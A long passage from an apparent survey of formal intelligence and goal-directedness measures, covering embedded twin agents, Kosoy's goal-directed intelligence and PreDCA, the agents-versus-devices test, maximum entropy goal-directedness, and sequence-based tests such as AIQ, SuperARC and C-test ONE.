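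| Rounds of mutual defection so far | Chance that an unrelated policy would also have defected throughout | Belief in being copies | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.20 | Defect |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.33 | Defect |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.45 | Defect |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.56 | Cooperate |

Both agents cooperate from the fourth round on. But if they had started with a belief of 0.05, and 10% of unrelated policies always defected, the belief would level off at about 0.34 and both agents would defect forever.

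Meulemans and colleagues argue that Ockham's razor supports a strong initial belief that the agents are copies, since a universe with two copies has about half the description length of one with two different agents. This argument is weakened by the fact that there are far more pairs of different agents than pairs of copies, and their combined weight can make up for the longer descriptions. "Always defect" is also a very short program, so unrelated agents may well share it, which makes mutual defection poor evidence that they are copies. Whether the agents' initial belief is above or below the threshold depends on the reference machine.

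### Embedded equilibria

Two cooperating twins are not in a Nash equilibrium, because either could gain by defecting if the other's move stayed the same. Meulemans and colleagues therefore define a subjective embedded equilibrium, which has two conditions:

- Each agent's policy is the best one according to its own beliefs about the universe, including what its actions indicate about the other agents.
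- What each agent expects to happen has the same probabilities as what actually happens.

Their convergence theorem applies to agents that have a grain of truth and never rule out any sequence of events. For any margin ε, there is a time after which, with probability at least 1 − ε, the agents are in such an equilibrium, except that their expectations may be off by up to ε. MUPI agents with either kind of oracle meet the conditions of a version of the theorem for games with private information. If all players in a repeated game share a prior and see every move, their play also approaches a stricter embedded equilibrium, in which all players agree on what a deviation by one player would imply about the others.

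The theorem is weaker than the word "equilibrium" implies, because the second condition tests beliefs only against events that occur, so an agent can be wrong about what would follow from actions it never takes. Meulemans and colleagues prove that in a general environment with unknown rewards, any combination of deterministic policies is a subjective embedded equilibrium for some set of beliefs. For example, all the agents could do nothing forever because they fear that acting would lead to disaster, as can happen with a dogmatic prior. This can also happen to agents without connected beliefs, but connected beliefs may make the problem worse, because an agent can treat its own departure from habit as evidence that it lives in a bad universe.

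### Objections to treating choices as evidence

The main objection to cooperating with a twin is that choosing to cooperate doesn't make the other player cooperate. Suppose that smoking were harmless, but that one gene caused both a desire to smoke and cancer. Smoking would be evidence of having the gene, but giving it up would not change anyone's genes. Causal decision theory, which most game theory assumes, judges an action only by its effects, so it recommends smoking in this case and defecting against a twin.

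Meulemans and colleagues reply that causal reasoning treats an action as an intervention from outside the system. They argue that an embedded agent's deliberation is part of the universe, so ignoring the evidence it provides makes predictions worse. This is persuasive for exact copies in identical situations, where one cannot cooperate while the other defects, but less so for agents that are merely similar. Predicting more accurately what will follow a choice also doesn't settle whether the choice should count as a reason for what follows, which is where the two theories differ.

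Another difficulty is predicting the result of an action that the agent is certain not to take. If twins are both certain to cooperate, calculating the probability that one would cooperate given that the other defects means dividing by zero, as in the case of the $5 and $10 bills. Meulemans and colleagues treat certainty as the limit of beliefs that leave a small chance of defection. If the beliefs are that any defection would be by both players, a player who defects should expect the other to defect too, so cooperation is the best choice. If they are that any defection would be by one player alone, defection is the best choice. Both sets of beliefs have the same limit, so observed behaviour can't distinguish them.

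It is also unclear how much of the cooperation depends on beliefs about whole universes. Meulemans and colleagues show that an ordinary Bayesian agent can also cooperate with its twin if it gives enough weight to an environment that copies its moves. Such an agent wrongly believes that its cooperation causes its twin's. Meulemans and colleagues consider a large weight hard to justify, but a simplicity prior would give this environment some weight because a program that echoes an action is very short.

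### Objections to the oracle

No program can compute a reflective oracle, and practical approximations will probably lack a grain of truth. Meulemans and colleagues regard neural networks trained on data from interacting agents as a practical counterpart, since they output a prediction without simulating the whole regress. They leave open whether the benefits of mutual prediction would fade gradually or disappear if the predictions were only approximately right.

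The agents must also share an oracle. Suppose two drivers approach each other on a narrow road, and each asks the oracle which side the other will probably choose, then chooses the same side. "Both left" and "both right" are equally consistent. A reflective oracle already fixes one of these solutions, so the drivers avoid a crash without communicating. If each had a different oracle, one might go left and the other right. The theory therefore explains how agents can hold consistent beliefs about one another, but it assumes part of the coordination that real agents have to achieve. Meulemans and colleagues acknowledge this and call for methods that work without a fixed point computed in advance.

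### From ideal predictors to a score

These results describe ideal agents but don't provide a way to score other agents. The obvious extension is to apply the Legg-Hutter formula to the larger class of environments that programs with a reflective oracle can simulate. Reflective AIXI would then have the maximum score, for the same reason that AIXI has it on the original class, and the test would include opponents as capable as the best agent. But the sum would still require a prior, so the results about bad reference machines would still apply. It would also require a choice of oracle, because an agent that prefers to drive on the left does well with one oracle and badly with another.

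Another problem with a prior over universes is that it doesn't give every agent the same test. In the earlier example, an agent that always cooperates meets a cooperator 80% of the time, while an agent that always defects meets one 20% of the time. Their expected rewards are 1.6 and 1.4, so the cooperator ranks higher. If both faced an even mix of opponents, they would get 1 and 2, and the defector would rank higher. Giving every agent the same mix of opponents would make their scores comparable, but it would leave out the similarity between agents that the theory was meant to capture.

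Scoring prediction alone would not help either. Twins that settle into cooperation and twins that defect forever both end up predicting each other perfectly, but the cooperating pair earns twice as much per round. The two pairs may differ only in how strongly the twins believed at the start that they were copies of each other.

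## Recognising an agent and scoring it without a fixed reward

Most of the scores described so far measure success by a reward that someone other than the agent has defined. Suppose a machine's only goal is to make paperclips, and it is very good at this. It designs factories, negotiates for steel and outmanoeuvres its competitors. It would score nothing in a test that rewards only making staples, but it would be odd to call it stupid for that reason.

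Averaging over a vast number of reward functions, as the Legg-Hutter score does, doesn't solve the problem. To score well, an agent must pursue whatever reward each environment offers, and the paperclip maker pursues only its own goal. It would score exactly 0 on Alexander and Hutter's symmetric reference machines. Tests of knowledge have the same weakness. A system that deliberately answers every question wrongly gets the lowest possible mark, although it may need to know all the right answers to do so.

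### Scoring the pursuit of useful subgoals

Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, argued that agents with very different final goals have reasons to pursue many of the same intermediate ones, such as acquiring energy and surviving. An agent that makes paperclips and one that makes staples would both benefit from harnessing energy from stars. One could therefore call an agent intelligent to the extent that it tends to achieve these common subgoals. The word "tends" allows for bad luck, much as averaging over environments does in the Legg-Hutter score.

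Such a score still depends on the final goal. A very impatient agent gathers few resources because it wants results now, and an agent that wants to die as soon as possible gathers none, however well it plans. Some tasks, such as answering a single question, also leave no room for subgoals. Turning the idea into a formula would require deciding how to weigh, say, a unit of energy against a year of survival. That choice would bring back a fixed reward, although a less arbitrary one than counting staples.

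The idea is to score an agent's intelligence first, then look at how equally intelligent agents differ and treat those differences as candidates for their goals. In decision theory, one usually assumes a goal first and then evaluates how well an agent pursues it.

Suppose an agent can go left or right from a starting point and then stays there. It stores a value of 3 for left and 5 for right. It also stores 5 for the start, because the start is worth as much as the best place it leads to. Raising the value of left to 8 changes the agent's preference, provided the value of the start also rises to 8. Raising only the value of the start to 7 makes the values inconsistent. Here, the values of left and right are the goal, and the value of the start follows from them. In a mouse's brain, it is much harder to tell which changes would alter the goal and which would only damage the reasoning.

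### Goal-directed intelligence

The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy proposed a score that lets the goal vary. Every policy is the best one for some goal and some beliefs, so this condition alone can't identify intelligent policies. A reward function can be defined to give reward only while the agent does what it was going to do anyway. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) prove a general result of this kind, that every system has at least one interpretation, possibly a trivial one, in terms of goals and beliefs.

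Kosoy therefore charges for the complexity of the interpretation. A policy π has goal-directed intelligence of at least g if there are a prior ζ (zeta) and a utility function U such that every policy π′ that does at least as well as π satisfies

C(π′) ≥ D_KL(ζ₀ ‖ ζ) + C(U) + g

"Does at least as well" means that π′ has at least as much expected utility, according to U and ζ. The terms are as follows:

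- **C(π′)** is the cost of the rival policy. It is a weighted sum of the length of a program, the memory needed to produce the policy and to run it, and the logarithms of the times these two steps take. Because of the logarithms, searching through 2ⁿ possibilities costs about as much as storing n bits.
- **C(U)** is the cost of the goal, measured in the same way.
- **D_KL(ζ₀ ‖ ζ)** is the charge for unusual beliefs. If the default simplicity prior ζ₀ were right, this is how many bits worse, on average, an agent that believed ζ would predict. It is infinite if ζ rules out something that ζ₀ allows.

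So g is the complexity of the simplest policy that does as well, minus the complexity of the beliefs and the goal. The following figures are invented.

| Behaviour | Proposed goal | Cheapest policy that does as well | Beliefs | Goal | g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong play in a board game | Win | 400 bits | 20 bits | 300 bits | 80 bits |
| Weak play in the same game | Win | 340 bits | 20 bits | 300 bits | 20 bits |
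| 400 random button presses | Press exactly these buttons | 410 bits | 0 bits | 410 bits | 0 bits |

The random presses get no credit because the invented goal has to contain the whole list, so its description is as long as the policy's. This isn't true of "win", because checking whether someone has won is much easier than finding the winning moves. The score also doesn't depend on the goal's content beyond the length of its description. "Make paperclips" and "make staples" have descriptions of about the same length, so pursuing either with equal skill gives about the same g.

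The formula doesn't include the agent's own program, so a player with a needlessly long program scores no higher than one with a simpler policy that wins as often.

If U and ζ are fixed, g is essentially what Eliezer Yudkowsky called optimisation power, which measures how small a share of the possible outcomes is at least as good as the one achieved. If one outcome in 1,024 is that good, the optimisation power is 10 bits. In Kosoy's version, the outcomes are policies, each weighted by 2^(−C). If the lowest C among policies that play as well as the strong player is 400 bits, these policies have a total weight of roughly 2^(−400).

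Kosoy at first thought that the score needed the penalty for computing time. Without it, "the best policy for U and ζ" seems to describe a perfect agent in barely more bits than U and ζ themselves, so g would be close to zero. Kosoy then noticed that the simplicity prior is uncomputable, so a program may be unable to follow that description. The score therefore also works with plain Kolmogorov complexity. A policy that no computable policy can match has infinite g on every reference machine. Finite scores change by at most a constant from one machine to another, whereas a bad machine can give "do nothing" nearly the maximum Legg-Hutter score. But the constant could well exceed the 60-bit gap between the strong and weak players above, so only large differences in score mean much.

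The penalty on beliefs is weaker than the penalty on goals. Kosoy intended it to exclude dogmatic priors, like those Leike and Hutter used to make AIXI obey an arbitrary policy, but it barely penalises a prior of almost the same form. For example, an agent might follow a list of 1,000 random button presses, and the goal being scored might be a high average reward over 1,000 rounds, which takes perhaps 20 bits to describe. If ζ gives a probability of 0.99 to an environment where the reward is 1 per round until the agent first departs from the list and 0 after that, and gives the other 0.01 to ζ₀, the divergence is at most log₂ 100, or about 7 bits, however long the list is. A rival that does as well must copy about the first 990 presses, so it takes nearly 990 bits to describe. The random list therefore scores over 900 bits. The formula needs either a stricter penalty on beliefs or a prior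 that the person scoring the agent cannot choose.

Kosoy conjectured that a high score also reveals what the agent wants. Under this conjecture, if two goals both give a sufficiently intelligent policy a high score, acting on one must also be nearly the best way to achieve the other. Kosoy later judged the formal statement probably false, though some variant might be true.

### Finding the agents in a world

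Goal-directed intelligence applies to a policy that has already been separated from its surroundings, but in the real world an observer must first find the agents. Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed a theory for this, called infra-Bayesian physicalism. It is "infra-Bayesian" because it uses sets of probability distributions instead of single ones and judges each choice by the worst distribution in the set. It is "physicalist" because its hypotheses describe the whole universe rather than what one agent sees.

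Each hypothesis covers both the physical world and the outputs of programs. Kosoy explained to Filan in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* that a universe runs a program if the universe would look different when the program's output was different. Suppose a lamp is on with probability 0.9 if a program outputs 0, and with probability 0.1 if it outputs 1. The two distributions overlap by 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, so the universe runs the program with probability at least 0.8. If the lamp behaved the same in both cases, it would be no evidence that the program was running.

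An agent is a program that takes a history of observations and actions as input and outputs the next action. To test whether a universe contains such an agent looking at a red room, one gives the program "red room" as input and compares the case where it raises its left hand with the case where it raises its right. If the universe differs between the two cases, that universe runs the agent with that input. The number of copies doesn't matter, and Kosoy argues that this number has no clear definition, since a computer that performs each calculation twice to guard against errors could count as running one copy or two.

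The theory then scores a program G by comparing what it actually does with what random policies would do in its place:

g(G) = −log₂ (probability that a random policy has at most G's expected loss)

Loss is the opposite of utility. If one random policy in a million does as well as G, the score is about 20 bits. If G's actions don't affect the loss, every policy does equally well and the score is 0. The observer must specify the prior, the loss function and the distribution of random policies. The list of button presses therefore can't be given its own convenient beliefs, but its score now depends on choices that goal-directed intelligence did not specify.

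Kosoy based a proposal for safe AI on this, called PreDCA (precursor detection, classification and assistance). The AI searches its hypotheses about the universe for precursors, which are agents that could have prevented the AI from coming into existence. It must then identify which of them are its users, infer what they want, and help them get it. To infer a user's goal, it gives each utility function U a weight of roughly 2^(g − K(U)), where g is the user's score for that goal and K(U) is the number of bits needed to describe it. For example, suppose a user scores 130 bits for a goal that takes 100 bits to describe, and 150 bits for one that takes 140. The weights are 2³⁰ and 2¹⁰, so the AI favours the first goal by about a million to one, even though the user scores higher for the second.

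The theory implies what Kosoy calls the monotonicity principle, under which running more programs can never make things worse. An agent can be sure that the universe runs a program, but never that it doesn't, because a more detailed description of physics might reveal the program somewhere. If outcomes are judged by the worst case, wanting a program not to run is therefore pointless. The principle rules out some human preferences, such as wanting to prevent suffering. Kosoy describes it as the most controversial part of the framework and has no settled answer to the problem. This is serious for PreDCA, because the AI might misread the goals it was built to find.

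### Agent or device?

A simpler approach is to ask which kind of explanation predicts a system's behaviour better. The idea comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished the physical stance from the intentional stance. In the physical stance, we predict a system from the laws of physics. In the intentional stance, we predict it by assuming that it acts sensibly on its beliefs and desires. A falling stone's path is easier to predict from Newton's laws than from a wish to reach the ground. For a strong Go program, "it wants to win" is a far shorter description than a list of its neural network's millions of weights. A thermostat is a borderline case, since the rule "heat when it is cold" and the goal "keep the room at 20 degrees" are about equally simple.

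Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned this into a calculation. A device is a rule that maps inputs directly to outputs. An agent is a goal together with the assumption that the system usually takes one of the best actions for reaching it. The two kinds of explanation start with equal probability. If M_d and M_g are the average probabilities that the devices and the agents give to the observed behaviour, then

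P(agent) = M_g / (M_d + M_g)

Orseau and colleagues tested this on a triangle that moves through a maze with walls and four coloured balloons. A device chooses each move based on its last move and the kind of cell in front of it. Four possible moves and six kinds of cell make 24 situations, so there are 4²⁴ (about 280 trillion) possible device rules. There are only four agent goals, one for each balloon. The table lists −ln of the probability that each explanation assigned to the path, so a lower value means a better explanation.

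| Path of the triangle | Device cost | Agent cost | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| In circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Along the walls | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Towards one balloon, then to another | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
| At random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device, with probability 0.92 |

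The direct path to the magenta balloon favours an agent by more than 900 to 1. The detour to the blue balloon favours one by nearly 100,000 to 1, despite its wasted steps, because hardly any simple reactive rule would reach that balloon. The triangle that switches targets counts as an agent only because Orseau and colleagues allowed for occasional changes of goal. With a single fixed goal, the penalty for the agent explanation rises to 92.1, and the comparison favours a device.

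The results match what most people would say about these paths, but they depend heavily on the four hand-picked goals. If any reward function were allowed, one could reward the triangle for visiting exactly the cells on its path, and running in circles would look purposeful too. A simplicity prior over goals would penalise such goals, but the devices would then include a program that does an agent's planning, so the penalty on a device explanation could never exceed the penalty on the agent one by more than a fixed amount. Orseau and colleagues suggest penalising devices for computing time. Since their model doesn't penalise agents for planning, they then propose doubling the penalty for the length of a goal to restore the balance. They give no reason why the factor should be exactly two.

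The model also assumes that agents make their mistakes at random. An average chess player facing a grandmaster is plainly trying to win, but loses through moves that looked good at the time. To predict those moves, an observer needs a model of what the player fails to see.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace the choice between agent and device with a continuous measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness or MEG. Their example is a mouse in the middle of a corridor with cheese at one end, equally likely to be on the left or the right. The mouse perceives where the cheese is and goes one way or the other. The calculation has four steps:

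1. Choose a utility function, here +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.
2. For every level of success the mouse could have, find the most random policy that achieves it. This policy assumes nothing about the mouse except how well it does.
3. Find which of these policies best predicts what the mouse actually does, measured by the average logarithm of the probability it gives to each move.
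4. Subtract the same figure for a predictor that considers every move equally likely.

If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best predictor gives that direction a probability of 0.8. Its average log probability is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2, or −0.50. Giving each direction a probability of 0.5 yields ln 0.5, or −0.69. The mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19.

| Chance of going towards the cheese | MEG |
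|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 80% | 0.19 |
| 100% | 0.69 |
| 0% | 0.69 |

A mouse that always avoids the cheese scores as high as one that always finds it, because neither result is likely to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give worse-than-random behaviour a negative score. Multiplying all utilities by the same number doesn't change MEG, but longer tasks can raise it, since they give more opportunities to show a purpose. The maximum MEG for ten left-or-right choices is 6.9.

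If the goal is unknown, one computes MEG for each utility function in a class and takes the highest value. MacDermott and colleagues tested both versions in CliffWorld, a 4 by 10 grid. The agent has to get from the top left corner to the top right without stepping on the cliff between them, while wind sometimes pushes it towards the edge. In the first experiment, they replaced between 10% and 90% of the best policy's moves with random ones. Both versions fell towards 0 as the share of random moves grew.

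In the second experiment, the agent always played perfectly, but the target grew from one square to four in each direction. MEG for the true goal fell, because reaching a large target is weaker evidence of trying to reach it. MEG for an unknown goal stayed high. The agent always went to the nearest part of the target, so a narrower goal that rewarded only those squares fitted its behaviour better than the goal the researchers had optimised it for.

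The result also depends on what the observer chooses to measure. Every deterministic policy has the maximum MEG for producing exactly the actions it produces, so computing a language model's MEG for the text it writes would reveal little. A policy that pursues something nobody thought to measure may score misleadingly low. Two almost identical policies can also get very different scores if a different first move leads them into different parts of the environment.

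In *Discovering when an agent is present in a system*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) use a causal test for agents, which checks whether a system would adapt if its actions had different consequences. *Discovering Agents* gives the example of a rock that happens to be the perfect size to reduce the flow of water through a pipe. The rock would not grow if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent. The test excludes accidental success, but it requires an experimenter who can change the pipe. MacDermott and colleagues point out that it also sorts systems only into agents and non-agents.

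### Objections from cheese, stones and black holes

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no such measure of goal-directedness can be objective. Some of their examples involve goals the agent's choices cannot affect. If there is no cheese, every path is equally good, so a mouse looking for cheese can't be distinguished from one that is just wandering. They conclude that the definition makes any agent goal-directed towards anything outside its influence.

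That conclusion doesn't follow for MEG, because MacDermott and colleagues proved that MEG is 0 for any goal the agent cannot affect. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge the theorem but reply that 0 is then also the highest possible value, so all behaviours are still equally goal-directed. This is true, but it isn't a problem for MEG, because all of them score the minimum. In another of their examples, the mouse ends up in a black hole whichever way it goes. They say the verdict depends on how one formalises the case, but if every path has the same utility, the most random policy is to guess, and MEG is again 0.

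These examples show that MEG measures evidence of a goal, not the goal itself. A mouse that wanted to reach the black hole would score 0 because it would get there whatever it did.

Their objection about detail is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, any food, or to keep the cheese from another mouse. Any of these goals would lead to the same run. Replacing the cheese with bread could distinguish some of them, but every experiment leaves other goals that it doesn't distinguish. Kosoy's penalty for complexity would favour the simpler goals. That may be the best available rule, but a person's real goals aren't necessarily the simplest ones that fit their behaviour.

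Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that looking inside a system will settle the matter. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. This is limited evidence, because the networks were tiny and the classifier saw only raw weights. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) both probes a model's internal representations and alters its environment to test whether its behaviour still fits the goal.

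### Having a goal, reaching it and modelling others

The mouse that always walks towards the smell of cheese has the highest MEG possible for its single choice. Its goal-directed intelligence, as Kosoy defines it, is close to zero, because "walk towards the smell" is about as short a program as "get cheese". These results are compatible because MEG measures how well a goal explains the behaviour, while Kosoy's score measures how hard it would be for anything else to do as well.

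Poor results are more ambiguous, because the agent may lack the ability or may not be pursuing the goal. Rajcic and Søgaard describe a method by Everitt and colleagues, who measure a language model's abilities in controlled tasks and then compute the best it could do with those abilities on a larger task. If those abilities would allow a success rate of 60%, a model that reaches 58% is limited by its abilities, while one that reaches 30% isn't fully using them. MEG would give the second model a low score without showing why it did poorly.

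None of these measures directly tests whether an agent models other agents, and modelling them can even make the agent's own goal harder to recognise. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine two mice competing for one piece of cheese. If the first mouse moves away from the cheese, the second has to decide whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. An observer trying to measure the first mouse's goal has the same problem. If the mouse bluffs on half of its first moves, its first moves give it a MEG of 0 for approaching the cheese, although they may be part of a better plan for getting it. Methods exist for analysing such situations as games, but the work grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

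Matching pennies is the extreme case, because a player who reasons perfectly about an equally good opponent tosses a coin every round. Its moves look the same as those of a player who tosses a coin without knowing it has an opponent. Its MEG is 0 for every possible goal, and its goal-directed intelligence is about as low, because a program that tosses a coin is very short.

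## Tests built from sampled programs

Kosoy's score, like the Legg-Hutter score, depends on shortest programs that no general method can find, so a test of a real system has to replace them with something computable. One approach is to draw programs at random and use them as environments, which avoids having to know their complexity. Another is to use Levin complexity, Kt, which counts a program's running time as well as its length, and to search for the program that generates each question with the lowest total.

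### Three early tests

In 1998, José Hernández-Orallo and Neus Minaya-Collado used program search to build the C-test. Its questions look like those in IQ tests. The examinee sees a few letters and has to continue the sequence. Short programs for a very simple machine generate the letters, and a question's difficulty is the complexity of the simplest program the search finds for it.

The designers also wanted every question to have one defensible answer. *Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026) illustrates their rule with the sequence a, b, b, c, c. The next letter is c if the pattern is "the nth letter n times", but d if it is "one a, then each later letter twice". Programs for the two patterns have similar lengths, so the sequence is unsuitable. The sequence a, b, c, a is acceptable because every short program that fits it continues with b. Hernández-Orallo calls a sequence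 unquestionable if no program of comparable length fits the visible terms but continues them differently.

Legg and Joel Veness state in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that the search had to run more than two trillion programs to find the complexity of one 15-symbol program. They also consider the C-test incomplete, because the examinee only continues sequences and never has to explore.

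Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, proposed an interactive test for people, animals and machines of any speed. An examiner could stop the test at any time and get a rough score, which would improve with more time. The test adapts to the examinee's level, and complex environments count for more than in the Legg-Hutter score. Each environment must respond immediately to actions, distinguish between agents, and balance rewards and punishments so that no agent gains by luck.

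A later experiment compared people with Q-learning, a simple algorithm that relies on a small table of averages, in worlds of three, six or nine cells. Legg and Veness report that the people did no better, and suspect that the worlds' random patterns suited an algorithm better than a human. Whatever the reason, a test on which people only match Q-learning misses most of what people can do.

Legg and Veness stayed closer to the Legg-Hutter score. Their Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient, or AIQ, is an average over N randomly drawn programs:

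AIQ(π) = [V̂(π, p₁) + V̂(π, p₂) + … + V̂(π, p_N)] / N

Here pᵢ is the ith program drawn, and V̂ is the reward that policy π collects in one trial with pᵢ. The formula has no weights because drawing bits at random already makes short programs more likely.

The programs are written in BF, a language with eight instructions. Legg and Veness added a ninth that writes a random symbol. In each round, a program reads the agent's actions and writes a reward and an observation. The test discards the roughly one in ten programs that need more than 1,000 steps in any round. The first bit of each program decides whether all its rewards change sign, so an agent that acts at random scores 0.

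The researchers compared this random agent with five learners, most of them on 10,000 programs. The simplest learner, Freq, tracks the average reward of each action and ignores its observations. The most complex, MC-AIXI, is a practical approximation of AIXI. In trials of 100,000 rounds, the random agent scored lowest, followed by Freq, three learners from the Q-learning family in increasing order of sophistication, and MC-AIXI. MC-AIXI did not lead in short trials, apparently because its richer model of the world takes longer to learn.

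This is the order Legg and Veness expected, and it stayed the same when the number of symbols or the order of reward and observation changed. That is some evidence that an ordinary choice of machine gives sensible results, although all these variants used the same small language. The sample also included nontrivial environments. Almost 40% of the usable programs had ten or fewer instructions, but the researchers could not understand many of those with about 30. AIQ cannot give the difficulty of any one environment, because the researchers know the length of the program they drew but not the length of the shortest equivalent program.

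### SuperARC

Language models revived interest in sequence tests. Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues, in *SuperARC*, published in *Nature Communications* in 2026, gave models 100 binary and 90 integer sequences and asked for a formula that reproduces each one. They sorted the correct answers into three groups: formulas that print the sequence as it stands, formulas that list the positions of the 1s, and everything else. The score is

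φ = δ₁ρ₁ + δ₂ρ₂/10 + δ₃ρ₃/100

where ρ₁ is the share of answers that do neither, ρ₂ the share that list positions and ρ₃ the share that print. Each δ lies between 0 and 1 and rises with how much the formulas compress the sequences.

On the binary sequences, ChatGPT-4.5 scored highest of the language models. Its answers were all correct but all listed positions, with δ₂ = 0.419, so it scored 0.042. Several models printed every sequence and scored about 0.008. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 got nothing right and scored 0. In the table, CTM/BDM, which estimates a string's complexity from the outputs of a very large number of small programs, scores 1.000.

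The scores do not support the broad conclusion, presented in King's College London's *New study introduces a test for artificial superintelligence*, that leading language models are still far from general intelligence. The method that received the perfect score is also used to estimate complexity in the scoring formula, and Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues say that it excels by design. The penalty for printing is also questionable. Most short strings have no description much shorter than themselves, so "print this" may be about the best possible answer for a random-looking string, yet it can receive at most a hundredth of the credit.

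Hernández-Orallo objects that SuperARC uses a fixed set of sequences, which can leak into training data, and that it does not rule out rival continuations of those sequences. The second objection matters because Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues treat finding a short formula for a sequence as a sign that a model can predict. If two equally short formulas reproduce a sequence but continue it differently, finding one of them does not show that the model has found the right continuation.

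The two sides disagree most about whether a test should draw on human culture. Language models scored much higher on the integer sequences, which Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues attribute to memorised associations between familiar sequences and their formulas. They therefore base their ranking on binary strings, which are less likely to appear in training data. Hernández-Orallo's new test, C-test ONE, instead uses human culture to define what is simple.

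### A language model as the reference machine

In C-test ONE, the reference machine is a language model and its programs are phrases in ordinary English. "The odd numbers" is a program, because a model that reads it can write 1, 3, 5, 7 and so on. Theorists have shown that a language model can carry out any computation if it has unlimited room to write out its working. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues point out that real models have limited room, so the reference machine is universal only in an idealised sense.

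The length of a program is not its number of words. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of one, and Hernández-Orallo defines the cost of a phrase s after a text t as

c(s | t) = −Σ log₂ P(sᵢ | t, s₁ … sᵢ₋₁)

Suppose a phrase has three tokens, to which the model assigns probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/64. Their code lengths are 2, 1 and 6 bits, so the phrase is 9 bits long. The model's probability for the whole phrase is 2^(−9), the same as the simplicity prior would assign to a 9-bit program. The more predictable a phrase is, the shorter it is as a program.

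The difficulty of a question is the Kt of the missing terms given the visible ones:

Kt = min { c(p | visible terms) + log₂ τ }

The minimum is over all hints p that let the reference machine continue the sequence correctly, and τ is the number of tokens the machine writes to do so, including its reasoning. Conditioning on the visible terms matters because they already reveal part of the pattern. If the machine needs no hint, the first term of the formula is 0.

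One question cycles through three lists, starting "1 star, sweet, monday, 2 stars, sour, tuesday". The lists are Michelin stars, basic tastes and days of the week. The examinee sees 13 terms, which include only four of the five tastes. Hernández-Orallo used Qwen3-14B, a model with 14 billion parameters, as the reference machine, and it responded to different hints as follows:

| Hint | Cost | Tokens written | Result |
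|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 bits | 5,820 | Wrong |
| "basic tastes" | 30.8 bits | 3,723 | Wrong |
| "5 basic tastes" | 31.6 bits | 1,184 | Correct |

Without the number 5, the model returned to "sweet" after the fourth taste and never reached umami. The difficulty is 31.6 + log₂ 1,184, or 41.8 bits. Describing the full sequence to someone who had seen none of it would take 131.5 bits.

Levin's search procedure tries programs in order of length and running time, and it finds a solution in at most about 2^Kt steps, where Kt is the difficulty in bits. Each extra bit therefore doubles the worst-case number of steps.

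### Excluding rival answers

C-test ONE also defines the rule against rivals precisely. Let p* be the program with the lowest complexity c(p*) that produces the whole sequence. After L visible terms, the sequence is unquestionable if every program that reproduces those terms and has complexity at most c(p*) + δ also produces the intended continuation.

The margin δ is the fewest bits needed to encode an exception clause, such as "except", which is 20.6 bits for Qwen3-14B. The margin can't be much wider, because "the same rule, but with a different next term" would then count as a rival to every rule, and no sequence could pass.

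Suppose the two patterns for a, b, b, c, c have complexities of 30 and 35 bits. The difference is less than 20.6 bits, so five letters are too few. A sixth letter, another c, rules out the pattern in which each letter comes twice. A longer prefix also raises the complexity of any pattern that lists the visible terms and then continues arbitrarily, because it has more terms to list. Hernández-Orallo tries a few prefix lengths between 5 and 60 terms and keeps the shortest that works.

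For this comparison, each rule's complexity must be measured without reference to the visible terms. A model that has just read a sequence needs almost no extra information to repeat it, so "repeat the input" would otherwise count as a simple alternative to every rule, however long the prefix.

The definition covers all simple programs, but a check can try only some of them. For each prefix length, another model writes up to six alternative programs that fit the prefix, and the software adds three standard ones, such as one that restarts the sequence. Three of the 51 final questions still had a simpler reading than the intended one. One prefix reads like "Mary had a little lamb", and the examinees continued the nursery rhyme. Another rule keeps only the last digit of each Fibonacci number, but the five visible terms involve only numbers below 10, so the ordinary Fibonacci sequence fits just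 as well. More alternatives of the same kind would probably not have helped, since any four of the six would have led to the same verdicts for Qwen3-14B. The check needed an alternative that continued the nursery rhyme.

### How a weak model can set a hard question

Following a rule is often much easier than inferring it from its results, and the examiner starts with the rule. C-test ONE produces its questions in four stages:

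1. Gemini 3.6 Flash, a fast and cheap model, receives a theme, such as snooker balls, with a target number of facts to recall and operations to perform. It writes a rule and the resulting sequence.
2. The same model, in a fresh session, carries out the rule without seeing the earlier result. The question is valid if the results agree repeatedly.
3. Gemini writes shorter versions of the rule and rivals to it, and the software looks for a prefix length at which the sequence is unquestionable.
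4. The reference machine sees the prefix with various hints. If one of them enables it to write the next terms, up to 20 of them, the question is certified and its Kt is known.

Hernández-Orallo repeated the last two stages with a smaller model from the same family, Qwen3-8B, and with Phi-4-reasoning, a model of similar size from a different developer.

| Questions | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-8B | Phi-4-reasoning |
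|---|---|---|---|
| Written | 151 | 151 | 151 |
| Valid | 107 | 107 | 107 |
| Unquestionable | 71 | 76 | 80 |
| Certified | 51 | 32 | 38 |

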